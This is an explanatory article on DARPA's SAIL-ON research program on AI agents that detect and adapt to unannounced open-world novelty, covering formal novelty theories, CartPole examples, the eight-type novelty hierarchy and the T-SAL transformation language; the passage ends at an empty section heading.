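# DARPA's SAIL-ON program and research on AI agents facing open-world novelty

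## Why DARPA started a program on novelty in 2019

From 2019 to 2023, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage technology for the US Department of Defense, ran a basic-research program called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). DARPA wanted to find out whether an AI agent already good at a task can notice and cope with a change in its world that neither the agent nor its designers had been told about.

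### Agents, planning models and open worlds

An agent is a program that observes its environment, such as a game board or a road, and chooses actions that affect it. Designers often write a planning model for the agent, which is an explicit description of each action, the conditions under which the agent can take it and the effects it will have. A chess planner's model would include the fact that a rook can slide along an open row or column, and the program would search for a sequence of moves that reaches its goal. Designers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and, over many attempts, shifts toward the actions that earned more. An agent trained this way may contain no written rule about rooks. It has a policy, a learned mapping from positions to moves, which works because the rules stayed the same throughout training.

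Either method can produce a strong player in a closed world, where the designers foresaw everything that can happen. In an open world, things can change in ways they did not foresee. Ted Senator, SAIL-ON's program manager, used chess to explain the difference in *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, the February 2019 DARPA press release that announced the program. The rules might change in the middle of a game, so that the board grows, the aim becomes capturing all the opponent's pawns, or rooks start to move like bishops. The planner would keep planning with the old rules, and the trained policy would keep choosing moves that worked under them. Senator said an agent should instead recognize that the world has changed, characterize how it changed, adapt its response, and update its model of the world. Researchers in the program called these steps detection, characterization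 and accommodation, with accommodation covering both the new behavior and the revised model.

DARPA published the formal definition a month later in *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the solicitation that invited research teams to apply for funding. Under this definition, a situation is novel if it breaks "implicit or explicit assumptions" about the agents, their surroundings or the ways they interact. The word "implicit" matters because programs depend on assumptions that their programmers never state. No chess programmer writes code asserting that the board will stay eight squares wide, but the number eight appears throughout the program.

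### Four neighboring problems

Several established research problems sound like this one, and the closest is open-set recognition. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) defines an open-set recognizer as an agent that sorts each input into one of its known classes or a reject class, and never learns new classes. DARPA's example in the solicitation was a set of digit images with letters mixed in. A good open-set recognizer marks a letter as "none of the above", but it cannot handle a change in the task or the goal.

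Out-of-distribution detection is the broader statistical problem of judging whether an input resembles the data on which the system trained. Even a familiar object may not resemble that data when seen in unfamiliar conditions. Mario Aguilar-Simon of Teledyne Scientific, a research company, gave an example at DARPA's 2021 workshop *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines*. His group added noise and other perturbations to the video game Pong. A monitor compared the game states it predicted with stored templates of past states, and it overrode the playing agent's first choice of action when uncertainty was high. Such a monitor doesn't need to identify what has changed, but it can miss a change of rules entirely. For example, if rooks began to move diagonally in chess, the board would still have the same pieces on the same squares.

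In transfer learning, engineers reuse what a system learned on one task to speed up learning on another. They might take a network trained on everyday photographs and retrain it on X-rays. People identify the new task, collect the data and supervise the adaptation before deploying the system. In continual learning, also called lifelong learning, a system learns one task after another and must keep its earlier skills. Aguilar-Simon's example was a machine that sorts recyclables. A standard classifier reached about 92% accuracy on ten classes of object. After training on 27 classes, a sorting system built on that classifier reached only 64.0%, compared with 88.1% for one using his group's lifelong-learning classifier.

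*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective that Senator co-wrote, distinguishes open-world AI from these problems mainly by how much time there is to adapt and who does the adapting. Continual learning usually deals with gradual change that stays within the agent's abilities, whereas open-world novelty is sudden and unannounced. Reinforcement learning typically needs millions of iterations, which an open-world agent does not have. Makers of self-driving cars collect surprises from a whole fleet, retrain the software and ship a new version, but an open-world agent has to recover by itself while it is running. An agent that uses reinforcement learning or transfer learning internally still counts as open-world AI, provided that it adapts unaided and from little experience.

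### DARPA's diagnosis, and how well it fits the record

DARPA started the program for military reasons. Troops face surprise moves by an adversary, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain, and Ted Senator doubted that more data would prepare AI for these surprises. In DARPA's announcement, he argued that self-driving technology had matured using data from tens of millions of miles, but on roads with known rules. He considered it impractical to gather similar data for military vehicles driving off-road in hostile territory, and even more so for autonomous systems in the air or at sea. DARPA also had plenty of money for AI. According to DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare*, it had recently pledged $2 billion to a multiyear effort called "AI Next".

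In its solicitation DARPA went through the history of the field and found that no earlier approach had succeeded at handling novelty:

- Expert systems, which apply rules written down from specialists' knowledge, had failed partly because they were brittle and partly because people had to keep paying to update them as the world changed.
- Case-based reasoning was meant to find a similar past case and adapt its solution. In practice its users kept the retrieval and dropped the adaptation.
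- Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was highly sensitive to changes in an example too small for a person to see.
- AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go, and Libratus, which beat professionals at poker, had generated their own training games in vast numbers, always under the same rules.
- Autonomous vehicles coped with new situations only after retraining on many miles of driving that included them.

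DARPA also objected that researchers commonly tested their solutions on novelty they had created themselves. These researchers knew while building an agent which assumption would break, so a good result might reflect their foresight more than the agent's ability to adapt. Because the field had no systematic measure of novelty, nobody could tell whether one team's novelty was harder to handle than another's.

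The background section of the solicitation contains no measurements, and its criticisms of earlier AI systems vary in quality. The criticism of expert systems was conventional, and DARPA had reached the same view of its own work. Mobility Engineering Technology's *DARPA Invests Big in Its AI Portfolio* describes the rule-based systems that the agency funded from the 1960s as "fragile and limited". The criticism of deep learning is true but only partly relevant. Invisible changes to a few pixels can show that a classifier is fragile, but nothing about the world has changed, and the classifier should respond as before. DARPA described the training of AlphaGo Zero and Libratus correctly, but neither program had been required to cope with new rules, so neither had failed to do so. Evidence of actual failure in Go programs came later. Holder and colleagues cite "cyclic attacks", an unusual strategy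 to which deep Go models proved vulnerable, but the novelty there is in the opponent's behavior, not the rules.

The solicitation's criticism of open-set classification was well founded. DARPA acknowledged that these techniques could partly identify new classes but objected that they went no further. A year later, Jafarzadeh and colleagues, whose laboratory had produced the first formal definition of open-world learning, described much the same gap. Earlier systems could detect unknown objects but needed a human to label every new item before they could learn it.

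At least one learning system of the time could adapt without a large dataset, which is evidence against a blanket verdict of failure. On 12 March 2019, three days before the solicitation appeared, DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019) publicized a robotic limb from the University of Southern California (USC). The limb, driven by artificial tendons, learned a walking task by itself after five minutes of random movement and recovered on its own when something disturbed its balance. Still, a loss of balance is a mild form of novelty because the task and the limb's mechanics stay the same. The group that built the limb also reported its success, and DARPA was complaining about this kind of self-reporting.

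That complaint is the strongest part of the diagnosis, though it rests more on reasoning than on a count of offending papers. Holder and colleagues repeat it in their retrospective and cite a 2018 study by Recht and co-authors on whether image classifiers that score well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, do as well on new images of the same kind. That study concerns overused test sets, a related but different weakness. The record of 2019 supports the claim that hardly anyone had tested agents on changes the agents could not have prepared for, but it gives less support to the claim that every existing method would fail such a test.

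### Goals, teams and money

In its solicitation for SAIL-ON, DARPA set three goals. It wanted to develop scientific principles for quantifying and characterizing novelty, create AI systems that act appropriately and effectively in open worlds, and demonstrate those systems in several domains, including one of military interest. It divided the work into three technical areas, each with its own kind of team.

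| Technical area | Who did the work | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Novelty characterization and generation | Domain teams, chosen by competition | Take a task that existing AI already handles, and build a novelty generator, software that inserts changes of chosen types into it |
| 2. Open-world capabilities | Agent teams, chosen by competition | Build agents that identify, characterize and respond to those changes in more than one domain |
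| 3. Evaluation and transition | A government team from federally funded research centers or government laboratories | Check the agents independently, choose a military application and run a final evaluation on it |

DARPA required each agent to face several domains so that teams would not tune an agent to one game. It also preferred generators that produce changes unpredictably over those that pick from a long list written in advance. It said the most important challenge for domain teams was to ensure that neither the agents nor their researchers could guess what was coming. DARPA also attached a first draft of a novelty hierarchy to give everyone a common scale, and asked applicants to improve it.

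Two features of the solicitation were somewhat at odds with the aim of surprising agents. DARPA allowed that some agents might need information from the generator, such as the level of a possible change or the fact that a change had occurred, though it asked applicants to reduce or remove this dependence. It also expected domain teams to give agent teams their generator software for use in evaluation. When the program ran, the evaluators worked behind a firewall. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), which covers the Monopoly testbed, describes an evaluation generator that its builders kept private and a separate example generator that agent teams could practice with.

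The program was scheduled to last 42 months, with 18 months for infrastructure and first capabilities, then two 12-month phases for harder challenges and the military evaluation. The second and third phases were options that DARPA could decline if money ran short or a team made too little progress. The solicitation listed 1 October 2019 as the assumed start date, but work began in November, according to Baker's article *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?* from USC's Information Sciences Institute. Because SAIL-ON counted as basic research, DARPA strongly encouraged teams to release their work under open-source terms.

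DARPA eventually selected ten agent teams and six evaluation teams, according to Holder and colleagues. SRI International, a research institute, led a group with the University of Washington and the University of California, Irvine. Murray reported in *ICS Researchers Receive $1.6M DARPA Grant to Advance Machine Learning* that Irvine's share was $1.6 million over three and a half years, enough to fund one postdoctoral fellow and three doctoral students. The Information Sciences Institute worked on Monopoly, while its partner, Purdue University, worked on ride-sharing. Baker reported that the two had been jointly allocated $1.2 million so far, with more likely to follow. Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, built an agent called Coltrane.

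Kitware, a computer-vision company, worked with Terrance Boult of the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, who co-wrote the open-world learning review, and Walter Scheirer of Notre Dame. Kitware (2020) announced the contract without a price. Federal Compass' *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-World Novelty (SAIL-ON)* lists $4.9 million committed under a ceiling of $6.9 million, but it is a weaker source because it comes from a commercial aggregator of contract data. One of these figures is a single university's share for the whole period, another is a running total for two institutions, and the third covers a full contract, so they can't be added up to get a program budget.

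### The earlier program on lifelong learning

SAIL-ON was DARPA's second attempt in a few years to build machines that adapt after deployment. DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017) announced Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), a four-year program under Hava Siegelmann. She reasoned, much as Senator did, that programmers cannot anticipate every surprise and that taking a system out of service to retrain it for each one does not scale. By March 2019, L2M supported 30 groups, including the USC robotics team.

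The two programs differed on the central obstacle, which for L2M was forgetting. A neural network stores all its skills in one set of numerical weights, so training on a new task can overwrite an old one, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. In one case from *Lifelong learning machines (L2M)*, a presentation from HRL Laboratories (Pilly, 2019), a network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by 134% over a series of tasks, but by less than 2% when the network also rehearsed replays of earlier experience. Many L2M teams looked to biology for remedies. According to DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018), the Irvine group planned to study how the hippocampus and the cortex divide the work of memory, and a group at Tufts University studied regeneration in animals such as salamanders. Senator's solicitation suggested a different set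 of methods, with plan recognition, fault diagnosis and belief revision alongside machine learning.

L2M also measured success differently. Its teams reported forward transfer (whether old tasks help with a new one), backward transfer (whether a new task improves old ones) and performance maintenance (whether old skills survive). At the 2021 workshop, Praveen Pilly gave HRL's results on six simulated driving tasks, which varied the vehicle, the side of the road, the rain and the light. Forward transfer was 12.08 on one schedule of tasks and 10.74 on another, far above the target of 1. Performance maintenance, which should have been above zero, was −0.24 and −2.09. SRI International's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II had a similar pattern, with forward transfer of 1.42 (any value above zero was good on SRI's version of the scale) and maintenance of −3.05. Going by the teams' own figures,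 L2M's systems seemed to learn new tasks quickly four years into the program but still got worse at old ones.

The programs sometimes overlapped. SRI's learner was not told which task it was on or when the task changed, and the game's rewards and workings differed between tasks, much like the situation in Senator's chess example. But the learner spent a fixed amount of time on each task, and SRI graded it on how well it did across all of them. SAIL-ON agents also had to report that a change had occurred. The program counted how many games or tasks passed before they did, and the changes came from a different team than the one that built the agent. By October 2021 Senator was managing both programs.

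## What counts as novel: the theories of 2020 and 2021

DARPA's solicitation defined novelty as a violated assumption, but the definition leaves open whose assumptions count and how far a situation must violate them. Researchers connected with the program soon published two more detailed accounts. One treats novelty as a change in the environment, while the other compares the current state of the world with everything the agent has encountered before.

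### Langley's account of environmental change

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, asked what would happen to an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water if it strayed into a different region. Unfamiliar kelp might foul its propellers, currents might drag it off course, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent might degrade its batteries. Langley worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, and the paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020. He stated the vehicle's problem as a task with inputs and an output:

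- **Given:** an agent architecture that uses expertise to operate in a range of settings.
- **Given:** expertise that supports acceptable performance across that range.
- **Given:** limited experience with an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes degrade performance.
- **Find:** when the changes occurred, and what revised expertise will support acceptable performance.

The expertise can be handwritten or learned. Langley assumed that a change lasts long enough to be worth learning about. He also assumed that it affects only part of the environment, so relearning everything would waste time. The agent therefore needs a component that performs the task, a monitor that compares observations with expectations, a diagnostic component that identifies the faulty piece of expertise, and a repair component that fixes it. If the vehicle keeps veering to the right, the diagnostic component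 might consider whether the cause is a cross current or a misaligned propeller before the repair component changes anything.

To describe what can change, Langley divided the environment into four parts, each of which can undergo its own kind of transformation.

| Part of the environment | What it covers | Example of a transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Spatio-temporal setting | The space in which the agent moves, and quantities that vary across it, such as salinity or wind | Water that was equally viscous everywhere becomes thicker in some places |
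| Structures | Objects, their categories and attributes, and the contents of agents' memories | A new species or type of vehicle appears |
| Processes | Physical events, the effects of agents' actions, and perception | Hailstorms begin, or an agent becomes able to jump |
| Constraints | Natural laws, and the goals and social norms of other agents | The rules of a race change |

This division suggested testable hypotheses, though Langley reported no experiments on them. He expected agents to recover more easily from changes to structures than from changes to processes. He also expected a global change, such as a shift in the viscosity of the whole ocean, to hurt performance more than a local one. But he thought agents would recover faster from the global change because it would give them more data. He wrote that a full theory would also need a formal notation for transformations, which he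 did not supply.

### World, observation and agent

In *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (AAAI 2021), Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues objected to building a theory out of transformations. They argued that if someone can enumerate the starting worlds and the transformations between them, the result is itself a closed world, so the theory must leave out some novelties. Their own theory is implicit, meaning it has functions for checking whether a given state is novel but no method for producing a novel state. They compared this to defining a shape by the equation f(x, y) = 0, which lets anyone check whether a point lies on the shape without knowing how to draw it.

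The objection is sound about completeness but matters less for testing, because an evaluator with a finite list of changes can still surprise an agent as long as neither the agent nor its builders have seen the list. Boult and colleagues also accept that a generative theory can be consistent with theirs.

Their framework has three spaces. The world space $\mathcal{W}$ contains the possible states of the world, and $w_t$ is the state at time $t$. The observation space $\mathcal{O}$ contains what the agent can receive, and the agent space $\mathcal{S}$ contains the agent's internal states. A perceptual operator $P$ connects the first two:

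$$x_t = P(w_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation at time $t$. It usually has fewer dimensions than $w_t$, so some of the world gets lost on the way. $P$ covers the sensors and any processing that happens before the data reach the agent, and the agent has no other access to the world. The agent then applies a state recognition function, which takes the new observation and the previous internal state and returns a new internal state and an action:

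$$f_t(x_t, s_{t-1}) = (s_t, a_t)$$

The action changes the world, and the cycle repeats. For an image classifier, which does not act on anything, the "action" is the label it outputs.

Novelty also depends on history. The experience tensor $E_t$ is the list of world states that the agent has been through up to time $t$. It is not the agent's memory, and only an oracle, meaning an evaluator with complete knowledge, has access to it. Two dissimilarity functions compare a state with this history. $D_w$ measures how different two states are in the world, and $D_o$ measures how different they are after passing through $P$. Both depend on the task, so two states that differ only in irrelevant ways can have a dissimilarity of zero. Each function has a threshold, $\delta_w$ or $\delta_o$, which the user chooses. A state $w'$ is then a

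- **world novelty** if $\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_w(w, w') > \delta_w$
- **observation novelty** if $\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_o(w, w') > \delta_o$
- **agent novelty** if $f_t(x) = \mathcal{N}$, where $x = P(w')$ and $\mathcal{N}$ stands for the internal states in which the agent treats its input as new.

The minimum picks out the state in the agent's past that is most similar to $w'$. If even that state is too different from $w'$, then $w'$ is novel. The history has to stop at $t-1$, because including the current state would make the minimum zero. In the 2020 preprint, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, the history ran up to $t$, which read literally includes the current state. Agent novelty, which needs no comparison with the past, occurs when the agent cannot match an observation to any of its ordinary internal states, or moves into a special state for novel inputs. An agent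 that confidently mistakes a zebra for a horse therefore has no agent novelty.

A new state may not matter, so the framework also includes regret, which is how much worse an action turned out than the best available one. World regret $R_w$ depends on the true state, and only the oracle can compute it. Observation regret $R_o$ is measured against the best that an agent could do with the same observations. Agent regret $R_f$ is specific to each agent, and is higher than observation regret if the agent uses its observations poorly. All three can be calculated only after the agent has acted.

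Boult and colleagues combine these ingredients into further types:

| Type | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unanimous | A world novelty that is also an observation novelty and an agent novelty, so the agent detects it correctly |
| Imperceptible | A world novelty that is not an observation novelty |
| Faux | An observation novelty or agent novelty without a world novelty |
| Ignored | A world novelty or observation novelty without an agent novelty |
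| Managed | A world novelty for which agent regret stays below a small value ε |
| Nuisance | A case in which world regret and observation regret significantly disagree |

The types overlap: three kinds of novelty, each present or absent, combine with high or low world regret and high or low observation regret to give 32 combinations, many of which carry more than one label. One label, "no novelty nuisance", applies to a state that is not new in any sense but has conflicting regrets. Nuisance here means a mismatch between what matters in the world and what appears to matter from the observations. This is a serious problem for evaluators, because if they grade an agent by world regret, they may penalize it for missing something that didn't appear to matter from its observations. Boult and colleagues recommend that evaluators avoid such cases or at least account for them in their metrics.

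### Three changes to a cart and pole

CartPole is a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright, and the cart within 2.4 units of the center of its track. The world state includes gravity (9.8 by default), the masses, the pole's length, the strength of a push (10) and any steady sideways force on the cart (normally zero). The perceptual operator passes on only four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

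Boult and colleagues could have measured dissimilarity as the plain distance between two world states. But that distance depends on the choice of units, and it would make a different starting angle look like a new world. They compared predictions instead:

$$D_o(w, w') = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(n_w(x'_t, a^*_t) - n_{w'}(x'_t, a^*_t)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $n_w(x, a)$ is the observation that would come next in world $w$ if the agent observed $x$ and took action $a$. The formula compares the next observations in the old world $w$ and the new world $w'$ when both start from the same observed state $x'_t$ and the agent takes $a^*_t$, the best action in the old world. The dissimilarity is the squared difference between these two observations, averaged over the states that the agent meets in the new world. It amounts to the prediction error of an agent that still predicts with the old physics. World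 dissimilarity works the same way but compares full world states instead of observations. Regret is the loss of the action taken minus the loss of the best action, where the loss is 1 if the pole or cart goes out of bounds at the next step and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that gravity increases moderately. No sensor measures gravity, but the pole starts to fall faster than the old physics predicts, so both dissimilarities rise. Once they pass their thresholds, the change is a world novelty and an observation novelty. But it makes little difference to the task. In simulations, an agent whose calculations still used the old value of gravity balanced the pole as well as before, which surprised the researchers. The same was true of reasonable changes to the pole's length and the strength of the push, presumably because the pole's lean still indicates which way to push. The higher gravity is therefore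 a managed novelty. It is also unanimous if the agent reports it, or ignored if the agent does not.

A steady sideways force had a larger effect because it changes which push is correct, and performance fell further as the force grew. Above 10, the force is stronger than the agent's push, and the pole falls whatever the agent does. The definition of a managed novelty has a weakness here, because even the best possible agent would fail, so regret is close to zero and the formula counts the novelty as managed.

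Suppose someone paints the cart red. None of the four numbers encodes color, so observation dissimilarity is zero. If the world state includes color and the world dissimilarity function counts it, the change is an imperceptible novelty, and a managed one because paint does not affect balance. If the function leaves color out as irrelevant to the task, the change is not a novelty. For an agent that watches the cart through a camera, color is part of the observation, and regret could be high if the agent's vision software cannot find a red cart.

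Finally, suppose the instrument measuring the pole fails and returns zero for both the angle and the angular velocity. These readings describe an upright, motionless pole, which is familiar. But they stay at zero when the cart moves, which the old physics does not predict, so the failure is an observation novelty. The two versions of the theory differ on whether it is also a world novelty. In the preprint, Boult and colleagues let the perceptual operator change over time, so the world stays the same and the failure is a faux novelty. In the AAAI version, they store the condition of the hardware in the world state, so a broken instrument can be a world novelty. The failure is a nuisance case in both versions. World regret is high because someone who could see the pole leaning would choose better pushes, but observation regret is low because no agent could do much better with those readings.

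### Hard cases

Boult and colleagues opened their paper with three questions on which earlier uses of "novelty" had been inconsistent. They asked whether a noticeable change counts if it does not affect the task, whether an imperceptible change counts if it affects performance, and whether a random sensing error counts if the world has not changed.

Langley's example of a noticeable change with no effect is a landscape that changes color while the agent collects objects. This is a transformation in his scheme, but his task statement covers only changes that degrade performance, so the agent may ignore it. In Boult and colleagues' framework, the evaluator can choose a dissimilarity function that ignores color, or count the change and call it managed. They warn against deciding too early what matters to a task, because new states can have unpredictable effects, and that favors counting the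 change. SAIL-ON required agents to report changes as well as perform, so an evaluator could mark an agent down for not reporting the new color even though the agent had met Langley's requirements.

When an agent cannot sense a change, it matters whether the change has effects the agent can observe. Boult and colleagues imagine a second cart and pole that the agent cannot observe and that never touches the main ones. A change to this hidden cart is imperceptible and managed. If the evaluator also scores detection, the change becomes a nuisance, because world regret then depends on something that no observation could reveal. They also mention an invisible pendulum that sometimes hits the pole, making it jerk in a way the agent can see. Langley's approach is more useful in this case because his diagnostic component is meant to infer hidden causes from odd behavior, whereas the implicit theory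 labels the situation without suggesting how an agent could work out the cause.

The accounts differ more clearly on sensor errors. A transmission glitch that corrupts the image of a familiar, static scene is an observation novelty but not a world novelty, so it is a faux novelty. Langley's problem statement excludes it because the change does not last. In his account, noise may slow detection but does not affect diagnosis or repair. A permanent blind spot does count as a genuine transformation, because he included perception among the environment's processes. His view of broken sensors is therefore closer to the AAAI version of the other theory than to the preprint.

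### Novel to the agent, or different from before

Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether novelty should depend on an agent's experience. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) argue in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* that it should not. If one CartPole agent trained only with gravity at 9.8 and another trained with many values, a switch to 12 is novel to the first and familiar to the second. An evaluator who wants to rank the two agents then has no shared novelty on which to test them. They say that two agents cannot face the "same" novelty unless their past experience is identical. They instead define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of who has been in them or when. They also criticize Langley for lacking a rigorous framework, and offer a formal language called T-SAL as an example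 of the theory he had asked for.

The reply is that the difference between two environments cannot show how prepared an agent is. If the agent with broad training does well when gravity changes to 12, its score may reflect that training rather than an ability to adapt, and an evaluator cannot tell which without knowing the agent's history. This matters a great deal for SAIL-ON, which was meant to test agents on changes they could not have prepared for. Molineaux and colleagues concede that agent-relative frameworks are useful for identifying how prepared an agent is for new challenges.

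Their objection is strong against the general definition in the 2021 theory. In an interactive task, each agent's actions affect which states it visits, so even agents that play the same games build up different histories. The objection is weaker against the measure that Boult and colleagues used for CartPole, which compares two worlds and requires only one reference agent. An evaluator can use the same reference agent for every agent under test. The result still depends on which reference agent the evaluator picks, and the dissimilarity from the old world to the new one may differ from the dissimilarity in the other direction, but neither problem rules out a fair comparison.

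By 2025 Holder and colleagues, including Langley and one of Boult's co-authors, had combined both ideas in one definition. It requires a sudden change in the environment, and also conditions that the designers did not anticipate or the training data did not cover. This excludes changes the agent has already trained for, but nobody can apply the definition without knowing what the agent's training contained.

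The framework is similarly limited in how far it unifies different tasks. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult and Scheirer, 2024), a book by SAIL-ON's Novelty Working Group, collects applications to two- and three-dimensional CartPole, image classification, handwriting, text and Monopoly. Each application needs its own dissimilarity and regret functions. In *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021), for instance, world novelties include new characters, writers and backgrounds. The paper identifies them from the labels in the data and calculates dissimilarity from a table of which classes the recognizer confuses with which. The tasks share terms, but a dissimilarity score for handwriting is not comparable with one for CartPole.

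In *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, a 2024 talk on what the program had taught researchers, Scheirer asked whether a single theory could reconcile environmental and agent-centric novelty, but did not answer the question. He also asked whether any existing theory makes predictions that could guide the design of agents. Boult and colleagues had made one such prediction in 2021, that novelty is harder to handle when the world and observation dissimilarities disagree, as when an image shows several things but has only one label. Scheirer listed how to choose a regret threshold as another unsolved problem. He used "nuisance novelty" to mean the unimportant changes that an oversensitive detector reports, a looser sense than in the paper he had co-written.

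*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) moves toward a single theory by replacing the three spaces with one general space and one dissimilarity measure, so the same definition can cover the world, the observations or the inside of an agent. The definition is guaranteed to measure novelty only "as long as the space and measure capture the novelty of interest", so a researcher must still choose between the agent's point of view and the environment's before using it.

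## The eight types of novelty and their formal definitions, 2019 to 2023

While researchers debated what makes a situation novel, the domain teams building SAIL-ON's testbeds needed a list of the kinds of change to put in them. They started from the prototype novelty hierarchy in DARPA's solicitation, which the program's researchers revised several times. By 2023 the hierarchy had eight types, and that year Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck wrote a formal test for each.

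### From three levels to eight types

DARPA wanted a hierarchy that would apply to any task, such as playing chess or recognizing cars in pictures. It warned applicants that the prototype's levels might be in the wrong order and some might be missing or redundant. The prototype also left out features that could matter, such as how often a novelty occurs and whether it is local or global. Applicants who proposed an alternative had to give examples of every level in at least one domain besides their own. DARPA's goal was an accepted theory of novelty, with measures that correspond to how difficult a change is for an AI system.

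Early tests in Monopoly used class, attribute and representation novelties, the first three levels in the prototype. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* describes a class novelty as one that introduces an unfamiliar kind of object, such as a new type of building alongside houses and hotels. An attribute novelty changes a property of something familiar, such as the color of a space on the board. A representation novelty changes how the game specifies its entities, much like a change of coordinate system. An example would be turning the picture upside down in Angry Birds. Monopoly agents received symbols instead of pictures, so the nearest equivalent was to scramble the board's layout or stretch one space over several positions.

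Some novelties were hard to classify even with these levels. The Monopoly team called a biased die a class novelty but was unsure whether it belonged to a new class, and decided that the distinction had no practical importance. The level also did not indicate how much a change would affect the game. For example, recoloring one Monopoly property and recoloring two are both attribute novelties, but their effects can differ. A player must own every property of one color before building on any of them, and Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two in their group. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build there at once, but if both turn lime green, the game is essentially the same as before.

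SAIL-ON's Novelty Working Group reorganized the hierarchy into eight types according to which element of the world changes. The new definitions include the old levels, so an object novelty, for example, can be a new class, attribute or representation of an object.

The sixth type had two names, "rules" and "environment." *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) called it "rules" and defined it as global constraints that affect all entities. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) used the same version, with examples such as a no-fire zone for everyone or a delay before anyone can carry out an order to fire. The final version calls it "environment" and covers any element that does not depend on a specific entity. This definition is broader because wind in one part of a map can count even if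 it never reaches most of the entities on the map.

Both versions remained in use. A list from January 2022 already had "environments", as did *NovPhy* (2023), which describes an Angry Birds testbed. But *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (December 2023) still had "rules", so a paper's date does not show which version it uses.

### The final list

Holder and colleagues published the final version with examples from chess. Each type covers new classes, attributes or representations of the element in the third column. "Other agents" means every agent except the one under test.

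| Group | Type | Element that changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Entities without goals | The board gains extra columns |
| Single entities | Agents | Entities with goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Single entities | Actions | The behavior of other agents | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static properties of the relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
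| Multiple entities | Interactions | Dynamic properties of behavior that affects several entities | A player who captures a piece also loses one |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Elements independent of any specific entity | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Complex phenomena | Goals | The objectives of other agents | Winning requires capturing one piece of each type |
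| Complex phenomena | Events | Series of state changes that do not each result directly from an agent's choice | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

The groups differ in how much of the world a description of the change must cover. For single entities, the description needs to cover only one object or one other agent. Multiple entities covers changes in how things are arranged or affect one another, such as swapping the rooks and bishops in chess, which leaves each piece the same. Complex phenomena covers changes that generally affect the environment or the agents as a whole.

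Goals do not fit well in the last group, because an opponent's objective belongs to a single agent. Molineaux and colleagues group the types differently, placing goals among the properties of individual elements and events among those of several elements. This leaves environment as the only general type. The chess example for goals is also awkward, because a new winning condition would normally apply to both players, while the definition covers only the objectives of other agents. Chadwick and colleagues thought the tested agent's own goal should stay fixed, since changing it would defeat the purpose of the experiment.

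The numbering also followed the order of the program's phases. Doctor and colleagues' table assigns objects to the first phase, the types from agents through interactions to the second, and the complex phenomena to the third. Within each type, teams usually made easy, medium and hard versions of a novelty. For a novelty that increased the range of an enemy missile, for example, Chadwick and colleagues proposed drawing the range from normal distributions centered on 50, 55 and 60 km, though they began with fixed values.

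### A formal language for changes

The definitions in the January 2022 list left so much room for interpretation that different groups built novelties to different standards. Molineaux and colleagues, including Kildebeck, the list's first author, wanted to give everyone the same standard. They wrote the new definitions in T-SAL (Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language), which they based on the notation researchers use for planning models.

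The standard notation is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). A PDDL "domain" lists the available actions with their preconditions and effects, and a PDDL "problem" gives one starting situation and one goal. An extension called PDDL+ adds changes that no agent chooses. A process changes a quantity continuously for as long as certain conditions hold, as when a pole swings. An event changes something instantly when its triggers are met, as when a cart's speed and angle come within the range that wins the game. T-SAL has actions, processes and events too, and it adds several features useful for describing open worlds:

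- Actions and events can create new objects.
- Events can happen with a given probability or at random times.
- Each action has a performer, so an action can work differently for different agents.
- Processes can follow arbitrary differential equations over time, whereas Molineaux and colleagues describe PDDL+ as limited to linear ones.

They did not try to make T-SAL compatible with existing planning software and deferred a complete specification of how to simulate it.

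In T-SAL, an environment is a pair $(d, sg)$. The domain $d$ describes how the world works. The scenario generator $sg$ describes how each new game or task begins, using probability distributions over the objects present and their starting properties. It also contains a performance calculation, which replaces PDDL's goal and gives each agent a score. A novelty is a sequence of transformations $\mathbf{t} = [t_0, \ldots, t_n]$ that turns one environment into another:

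$$(d, sg) \xrightarrow{\ \mathbf{t}\ } (d', sg')$$

R-transformations change the domain. Molineaux and colleagues define 30 of them, which add or remove components such as object types, preconditions and processes, or change how often an event occurs. T-transformations change the scenario generator, for example by replacing the distribution of starting positions or the performance calculation. In CartPole with added blocks, making each push use up part of a limited resource requires R-transformations, while doubling the blocks' starting speed requires a T-transformation. The letters come from Wiggins's 2006 theory of creativity, in which R stands for the rules that constrain a universe of possibilities and T for the rules for moving through it.

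### One test, step by step

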